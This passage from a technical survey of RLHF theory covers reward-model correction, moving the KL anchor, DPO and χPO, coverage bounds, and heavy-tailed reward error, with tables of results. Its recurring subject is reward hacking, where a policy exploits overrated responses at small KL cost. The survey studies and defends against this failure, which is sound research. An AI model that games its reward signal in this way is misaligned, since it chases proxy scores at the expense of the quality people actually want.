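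Other methods avoid the density ratio. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO. In its experiments, this sped up training and improved results on a separate evaluation set. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead collects new labels on responses drawn from the optimized model, favouring those the model now rarely produces. Labels on typical responses can reveal what the reward model overrates, but good responses that it underrates will have become rare, so only this kind of sampling is likely to find them.

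### Training in stages

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. The first is ordinary RLHF. In each later stage they:

1. compute every comparison's weight under the current policy and train a reward model on the weighted data;
2. move the KL anchor, so that the penalty measures distance from the current policy instead of the SFT model;
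3. reset the optimizer and the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards;
4. run PPO on another 100,000 generated responses.

After the first stage, the method replaces the SFT model as the reference model because the corrected reward model should be accurate near the current policy. The SFT model remains in the denominator of the importance weight throughout because it generated the responses being compared.

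In place of human raters, the experiments used a gold model, a larger reward model whose scores were treated as the truth. It labelled the training comparisons and judged how often each trained policy's output beat the dataset's reference response. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
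| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The Pythia 1B summary results are averages over three complete repetitions, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The other results come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the Pythia 1B win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The three-stage method took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for PPO.

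The full method beat ordinary RLHF in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one on chat. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model and the team had not tuned PPO's KL coefficient. They did try other coefficients for the 1B model, which improved PPO's gold score, but it remained below the full method's.

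### How much credit the correction deserves

The method changes the reward model, the anchor and the value network together. Ackermann and colleagues tried to separate these changes in one set of runs with Pythia 1B, using a single random seed.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the optimizer and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL anchor moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
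| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor while leaving the original reward model unchanged produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The full method adds another 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. The repeated runs varied enough that the 1.1 points could easily be noise, and the 4.2 points are not established either, because they come from a single run.

Even those points may not come from the weights. The team did not retrain the reward model with every weight equal to one. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make different mistakes from the first, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes could improve just because its reward model changed. Because the weights are so close to one, this seems a serious alternative explanation.

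If the correction caused the gains over PPO, the win rate might be expected to rise with the exponent, at least until the variance became too great. Another set of single two-stage runs showed no such trend. The win rate was 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. The argument for reweighting also implies that the reward model should be retrained as often as possible, yet longer intervals between retrainings gave better results. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because the value network is inaccurate at the start of each stage.

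The ablation therefore shows that off-policy correction could explain about a third of the gain, but the results are also consistent with it contributing nothing. Running an equal-weight control over several seeds would do much to settle the question.

An overlapping group later reran the experiment and found a much larger gain (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network. Pythia 1B finished at 21.0% without the correction and 57.6% with it. But the uncorrected runs averaged 55.8% at their best point before collapsing, so stopping them in time would have given nearly the same result. The corrected figure comes from a single seed, and the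 comparison again has no run with equal weights. Ono and colleagues reached 60.0% without retraining the reward model, by giving less weight to responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the policy update.

### Moving the anchor alone

Moving the anchor seems hard to justify if the reward model stays the same, because the penalty no longer keeps the policy where that model is accurate. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a different reason for the technique, which it calls a reference policy reset. In long training runs for reasoning, the KL term can dominate the loss and slow learning, and a reset lets the policy keep improving.

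In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the moved anchor on the summarization task without reweighting or retraining the reward model.

| Model | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, moved anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
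| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The 78.1% for Pythia 1B is higher than the 73.6% that the full off-policy method achieved with the same gold model. The comparison is loose because the training algorithm and tuning also differed, but it adds to the evidence that the anchor produced most of the earlier gain. The advantage did not appear in chat, where moving the anchor gained 0.5 points for one Qwen model and lost 0.5 and 3.6 points for two others.

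A moved anchor might be no more than a weaker penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, the closed-form solution applies repeatedly, and after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the optimum for a fixed SFT anchor with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Five stages at $\beta = 0.3$ should therefore match one long stage at $\beta = 0.06$. In the experiment, the two runs reached similar proxy rewards at the corresponding point, but the run with the moved anchor had a much higher gold reward. Lowering the coefficient step by step with a fixed anchor helped, but less than moving the anchor.

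Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the difference to where training settles. Within each stage, the gradient first spikes and then shrinks as the policy reaches a flat region, where small changes in its parameters barely affect the proxy reward. As the gradient shrinks, so does the reward model's error on the policy's own responses. They prove a link between flat regions and accurate rewards, but only for policies with continuous, normally distributed actions, which language models do not have.

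Moving the anchor can help even when the reward is exactly right. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. Simple policy-gradient training first raises the average reward by favouring good responses over the best one, whose probability becomes tiny. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward then grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming so unlikely.

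Moving the anchor to the latest policy allows a strong penalty at each stage. If training solves every stage accurately enough, the shortfall from the maximum reward after $T$ stages is at most $\beta\ln(2\,\mathcal{C})/T$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the average number of attempts the starting model needs. With $\mathcal{C} = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, fifty stages bring the policy within 0.05 of the maximum. This bound explains why moving the anchor can raise the optimized reward faster, but not why gold reward was higher in the summarization experiment at about the same proxy reward.

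Huang and colleagues also separate the KL anchor from importance weighting. In one PPO variant they analyze, the policy at the start of each stage generates the batch, supplies the denominator of the importance weights and serves as the KL anchor. If the trainer draws fresh responses at every step, the importance weights disappear, but the proof still relies on a strong penalty toward the policy from the start of the stage.

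## Offline preference training and why a small KL does not ensure coverage

When the SFT model writes every compared response, as in the textbook pipeline, the reference model has collected the data and resembles a logging policy more closely than anywhere else in RLHF. Offline preference training, in which the comparisons are fixed and nobody labels new responses, is the simplest setting for asking whether a KL penalty toward that model then guarantees a good policy.

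### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning. They start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. With the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss on a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

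$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The language model is thus also a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log ratio as its implicit reward. In the earlier three-response example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the second response from 0.25 to 0.39 and lowers that of the first from 0.70 to 0.40. The log ratios are 0.44 and −0.56, which differ by 1, as do the two proxy rewards.

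DPO turns the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into a score and uses it to predict the rater's choice. The ratio looks like an importance weight, but DPO does not use it to correct for how often the logging policy chose a response. The loss would still have $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the denominator if some other model had written the responses.

When a public dataset's SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch with the true source. This cannot recover the source exactly, because a response's share of the preferred responses is its source probability times twice its win rate against the source. If the source probabilities in the example are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the true scores are 0, 1 and 2, the fitted reference has probabilities of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The fitted reference may be a better starting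 model, but its probabilities are not the propensities with which the source produced the responses.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the reference model as a design choice. They found that a stronger reference can improve DPO, but only when it is similar to the model being fine-tuned. An engineer cannot choose a propensity in this way, because the process that generated the data determines it.

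### Coverage and pessimism

Suppose a reward model $\hat r$ has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. A new policy $\pi$ writes different responses, with importance weights $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on its responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r| = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w\,|\hat r - r|\big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

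The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover $\pi$. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and $C(\pi) - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence. Some papers use a stricter measure, the largest weight instead of the average squared weight.

Single-policy coverage means that the coefficient is small for one target, such as the best policy that a trainer hopes to match. All-policy coverage requires this for every policy that training could return, including the bad ones, and is much harder to achieve. Ordinary training may need all-policy coverage because it favours responses that the reward model overrates, and the worst overestimates tend to occur where there is little data.

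Pessimism avoids this by scoring uncertain responses low. Suppose the engineer knows a margin $b$ such that $|\hat r - r| \le b$ for each response, and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest average of $\hat r - b$. Then for any target $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; V(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b].$$

The first step holds because the pessimistic score never exceeds the true reward, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximizes that score. Only the uncertainty about the target remains. If the engineer maximizes $\hat r$ alone, the last term also includes the uncertainty about $\hat\pi$, which could be any size. Swaminathan and Joachims' variance penalty for recommender logs is an earlier form of pessimism. A KL penalty would have the same effect if it were large wherever the reward model is unreliable.

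### A cheap move to a rare response

Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of $10^{-9}$. A new policy raises this to 0.01 and scales down all the other probabilities to make room. The KL divergence and the coverage coefficient are

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.15, \qquad C = \frac{0.01^2}{10^{-9}} + 0.99^2 \approx 100{,}000.$$

A divergence of 0.15 nats is small compared with the 18 nats of OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter summarization policy. But a dataset of 100,000 comparisons from the reference model has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing this response, so the reward model has to extrapolate its score from other responses. A small divergence becomes a less reliable sign of coverage as the response gets rarer.

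| Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | 0.40 | $10^{16}$ |
| $6\times10^{-61}$ | 0.01 | 1.33 | $1.6\times10^{56}$ |

The last row is the 200-token response from the PAC-Bayes example. Good coverage requires a small KL because $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. A small KL does not ensure good coverage, though, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio, while $C$ grows with the ratio itself.

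Poor coverage does not always do much harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong score can lower the new policy's expected reward in the example by at most 0.01, because the policy moves only 1% of its probability. In general, a policy moves at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ of its probability, so a small KL limits the damage from bounded errors, though not from unbounded ones. At 2 nats this bound reaches 1 and no longer gives any protection. At 18 nats, a policy could give nearly all its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in 66 million samples.

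### A counterexample with four responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularization does not give single-policy guarantees, even if the reference model wrote every response and the true reward is among the candidates. Their construction has four possible responses, $n$ comparisons and two candidate reward functions.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Other candidate |
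|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidates then fit the comparisons equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. No method could reliably find the rare good response from such data. But the policy that always gives the safe response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do nearly as well as that policy.

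Suppose $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1/\sqrt n \approx 0.03$, and training picks the wrong reward. The KL-regularized optimum then gives the rare bad response a probability of 99.99%, up from 0.05% under the reference model, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by $e^{1/\beta}$.

With this prompt alone, a larger $\beta$ solves the problem. At $\beta = 0.145$, the policy earns only 0.03 less than the safe response. The full proof therefore adds a second, equally common prompt, on which the safe response is better than the others by $\ln 2/(2\ln n)$, or 0.05 in this case. With a $\beta$ large enough for the first prompt, the policy barely favors any response on the second. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the average shortfall is at least a constant times $1/\ln n$, so halving that bound requires squaring the number of comparisons.

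The formal result also covers DPO+SFT, a variant that adds an imitation term to the DPO loss to make it pessimistic. Running PPO instead of DPO would not help either, because the policy in the example is already the exact KL-regularized optimum for the fitted reward.

### The chi-squared link function

Huang and colleagues fix the problem by changing one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) has

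$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The method also clips the difference between the two scores. The new link function corresponds to a penalty on the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term is kept because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula that recovers a reward from a policy no longer holds.

In the one-in-a-billion example, the ratio is $10^7$. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO reaches that ratio when the response's implicit reward exceeds the others' by 0.8, whereas χPO requires a gap of about 500,000. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the ratio at the optimum can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$ with a KL penalty but only about $1 + R/\beta$ with the mixed penalty.

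The chi-squared part acts as pessimism because it grows with the same quantity as the possible error. The reward model can overrate the chosen policy by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of $\beta\,C(\hat\pi)$. Leaving constants in the penalty aside,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \beta\,C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

whatever policy training selects. No such inequality holds with KL in place of $C$, since KL can stay at 0.15 while $C$ reaches 100,000.

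With $\beta$ tuned for a target $\pi$, the resulting guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; B\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, $B$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The shortfall depends on coverage of the target alone. In the two-prompt counterexample, the formulas for the two optima give the following shortfalls when training picks the wrong reward.

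| Comparisons | KL penalty, best β | Mixed penalty, β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

For a language model, the guarantee is still too loose to be useful. The summarization dataset in Huang and colleagues' experiments has 92,900 training comparisons. Since $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, $C$ exceeds 92,900 for any target more than 11.4 nats from the reference model, even without the other factors in the bound. One of these factors, $e^{2R}$, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, where a rater's choice between a very good and a very bad response reveals little about the size of the difference. If raters would prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, $e^{2R}$ is about 9,800.

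### Experiments with chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's summaries beat those in the dataset, and averaged the win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
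| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the first row, the difference between the two methods is within the noise. But χPO degrades much less under longer training and a weak penalty. Some of this is expected, because the same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty in χPO, whose policies stayed closer to the reference model. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal KL, or tune $\beta$ separately for each.

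The experiments also departed from the theorem. To stabilize training, the team replaced $z$ in the link function with a power of $z$ and tried a few settings of two parameters that DPO does not have. In five of the six rows, they appear to have used $z^{1/4}$, which gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared and a weaker guarantee. So the results support a penalty stronger than KL, but they are only a loose test of the chi-squared theory.

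### Guarantees that keep the KL penalty

Several positive results each add something to the ordinary KL penalty. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as a bandit problem with a KL-regularized objective. They point out that existing offline methods need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is infeasible for text. They instead make the reward estimate pessimistic before optimizing it. They prove this works when the true reward is a linear function of known features, so that a rating of one response carries information about others.

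*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF that samples from the current policy. These fresh, unlabeled samples are the "online" data in the title. DPO evaluates its log ratios only on responses in the dataset. If training halves the probabilities of both responses in a pair, the difference between their log ratios does not change, and neither does the loss. The lost probability can go to responses to which the reference model assigns zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Song and colleagues prove that all-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient to rule this out for DPO.

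In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy is at most $2R/\beta$ nats from the reference model, so the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. This requirement is weaker than all-policy coverage but still demanding. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 40 nats, which allows a policy to put all its probability on a response that the reference model writes once in $10^{17}$ samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL can permit exponentially large probability ratios, so they assume that the largest ratio within the limit is reasonably small. They also conjecture that KL is too weak to produce pessimism, and Huang and colleagues' example supports this.

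The paper suggests adding a KL penalty, measured on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, this reduced the KL divergence between a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and its reference from 69 to 49 nats, and raised the model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Measuring KL on the policy's own responses evidently helps, even if it does not ensure coverage.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that single-policy coverage is enough for a KL-regularized objective if the learner subtracts an explicit uncertainty term from the estimated reward. The number of records needed for a shortfall of $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the usual theory without regularization. They measure coverage partly by how much two candidate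 reward functions that nearly agree on the data can disagree on a new response. This measure is more realistic for text than a ratio of probabilities, because a reward model may score a new wording correctly if it has learned from similar ones.

Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition when the penalty is chi-squared. But they judge each policy by the objective that includes the penalty, and this penalty already keeps the best policy near the data.

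In May 2026, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settled the case of finitely many contexts and actions, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner averages the observed rewards of each action in each context and subtracts a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the action appears there. An action that never appears gets a margin of 1, the full range of the reward. The learner then puts these lowered rewards into the usual formula for the KL-regularized optimum. With $S$ contexts, $A$ actions and a largest ratio of $C_\infty$ between the optimal policy and the reference, its shortfall is of order

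$$\frac{S A\,C_\infty}{\beta n} \ \text{ under a strong penalty,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{S A\,C_\infty}{n}} \ \text{ under a weak one,}$$

and no other method can do better in the worst case. For a shop with 10 types of visitor, 80 items, $C_\infty = 5$ and a million records, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.008 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.063 under a weak penalty. For 200-token responses, $A$ is about $10^{940}$, and nearly every response would get the maximum margin.

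Ji and colleagues assume "for simplicity", as Zhao and colleagues did, that the reference policy also generated the data. This assumption makes the reference a logging policy by definition, so their theorem cannot show that an SFT model is one. The theorem also relies on the margin, not the KL penalty, to handle uncertainty.

KL regularization can work without pessimism, but the guarantee can be weak when $\beta$ is small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for a learner that uses its reward estimate without a pessimistic correction. The proof relies on the fact that every KL-regularized optimum stays within a bounded ratio of the reference. According to Ji and colleagues' comparison, the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. This result is compatible with the four-response counterexample, where success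 is measured by true reward alone and a large $\beta$ therefore lowers it.

### What real preference data provide

| Guarantee | Who wrote the responses | Feedback | Policies the data must cover | Source of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | Reference model | Comparisons | All | None |
| RLHF with fresh samples (Song and colleagues) | Reference model | Comparisons | All within $2R/\beta$ nats | None |
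| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | Reference model | Comparisons | The target | Chi-squared penalty |
| Linear rewards (Xiong and colleagues) | Any fixed dataset | Comparisons | The target | Explicit margin |
| KL-regularized bandits (Zhao and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) | Reference model | Observed rewards | The target | Explicit margin |

Few real datasets meet the condition on who wrote the responses, and the ones used in the papers' own experiments don't. Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues both trained Pythia models on summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected before Pythia existed. For chat, Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models.

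The condition is stricter than the mathematics requires. If the reference model wrote a share $\alpha$ of the responses, the earlier argument about mixtures of sources also limits the coverage coefficient under the data distribution $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right] \;\le\; \frac{C(\pi)}{\alpha}.$$

In OpenAI's comparisons, the 1.3-billion-parameter reference model wrote 3.0% of the summaries. If OpenAI assigned sources to posts at random, the coverage coefficient grows by a factor of at most 33, and an error bound that depends on its square root grows by a factor of at most 6. A reference model that wrote nothing in the dataset, such as Pythia, has $\alpha = 0$, so this argument gives no bound. Its coverage depends on how much its responses resemble those of the actual sources.

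Having comparisons instead of observed rewards is a smaller obstacle, since Zhao and colleagues extend their results to pairs. But they assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and so do Xiong, Song, Huang and their colleagues. The theorems also assume that the model can represent the true reward or the policy it implies, or that the fitted reward is already accurate on the reference model's responses. Nobody can verify this for human preferences, and a misspecified reward model will still have some error however many comparisons it is trained on.

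If raters' preferences can be circular, no choice of penalty restores the single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover the best policy well, with no ratio above 2. For any learning method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of them some other policy beats the learned one at least about 53% of the time on average.

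## Heavy-tailed reward error within a small KL budget

A small KL divergence limits the harm from bounded reward errors, but most reward models output a number with no upper limit. The harm possible at a small KL then depends on how rare very large errors are and whether they fall on good or bad responses.

### Sampling noise and fixed errors

Estimates from a recommender's log are wrong mainly because the log is a finite sample. If a shop displays an item 10,000 times and 5% of visitors click, the standard error of the click rate is 0.22 percentage points. After a million displays, it is 0.022 points. A fresh log could also be used to detect a policy whose estimate was high only by luck.

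A reward model's score is $\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \xi(x,y)$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\xi$ is the error. The error is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so a response that the model overrates by three points is overrated by three points every time it is scored. The trainer can score as many responses from a policy $\pi$ as the computing budget allows, and their average score approaches $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\xi]$. Scoring more responses gives a more precise estimate of this sum but doesn't reduce $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\xi]$.

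Training can therefore exploit the error. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda\xi}$, so it amplifies overrating exactly as it amplifies quality. Differentiating the average true reward under this optimum gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\hat r).$$

Weakening the penalty improves the true reward as long as scores and true rewards correlate positively across the current policy's responses. A test set of SFT responses measures this correlation only for the SFT model, where the policy starts.

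### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any budget $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has a mean proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\epsilon$. A tail is heavy if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$.

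The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Because the favoured responses all score more than $t$, the mean rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\hat r > t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail $-\ln\Pr(\hat r>t)$ can stay far below $t$.

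Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$ for every $t$ above 1, so that its mean is 2. A score above $10^8$ then has a probability of $10^{-16}$. Raising this to $10^{-4}$ costs

$$10^{-4}\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-16}} + 0.9999\,\ln 0.9999 \approx 0.003 \text{ nats}.$$

This adds at least 10,000 to the mean proxy reward, and about 20,000 under this distribution, because scores above $10^8$ average $2\times10^8$.

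When the tail is lighter, the same construction gains little reward for the KL divergence it uses. Raising the probability of a score above $t$ to $1/t$ adds between one and two points to the mean, and the table gives the KL divergence this requires, in nats.

| Threshold $t$ | Power law, $t^{-2}$ | Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 | 50 |
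| 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.99 | 500 |

For normally distributed scores, it is much cheaper to shift the whole distribution up by one point, which costs 0.5 nats.

Best-of-n sampling cannot exploit a heavy tail with so little KL divergence, because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than $n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and the power-law scores, its mean proxy reward is only about 56, at a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats.

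Such policies exist by the theorem, but training may not find them. With a fixed $\beta$ and a heavy tail, the RLHF objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. They consider the low-KL failure more plausible when a trainer caps the KL or adjusts $\beta$ to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Rarer and more extreme exploitation then yields more reward per nat of KL.

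A real language model has finitely many responses because their length is limited, so its rewards are bounded and a heavy tail can only be an approximation over the range that matters. A trainer could also force the rewards into a narrow range, like the one London and Sandler's theorem assumes. This stops the exploit but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward would remove its incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

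### The limit for light-tailed errors

With light tails, a small KL does limit how much error a policy can gain. For any function $f$ of the response, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{f}}{\pi}\right] \le \ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{f}}{\pi}\right] \le \ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

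This is the inequality behind the KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds, with responses in place of decision rules. Let $\mu$ be the average error on the reference model's responses. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\lambda(\xi-\mu)}] \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Setting $f = \lambda(\xi-\mu)$ and dividing by a positive $\lambda$ gives

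$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\xi] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\xi] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies this bound to the reward itself and concludes that no training algorithm can exceed it. With $\sigma = 1$ point, the error can grow by at most 0.07 points at 0.003 nats and by 6 points at 18 nats. If the error is heavy-tailed, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\lambda\xi}]$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the argument gives no bound.

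The inequality also shows why the low-KL policy in the power-law example achieves nothing useful. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, a policy 0.003 nats from the reference model can change the true reward by at most 0.07 points, while the proxy reward rises by 20,000.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the average true reward above any level. Because the two are independent, the factor $e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda\xi}$ acts on true reward and error separately, so at a given $\beta$ the policy's true rewards have the same distribution as if the reward model made no errors. The errors only add KL. If the true reward and the error are both normal with a variance of 1, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ gains two points of average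 true reward with a KL of 4 nats, while a perfect reward model would need only 2 nats for the same gain.

### When errors depend on quality

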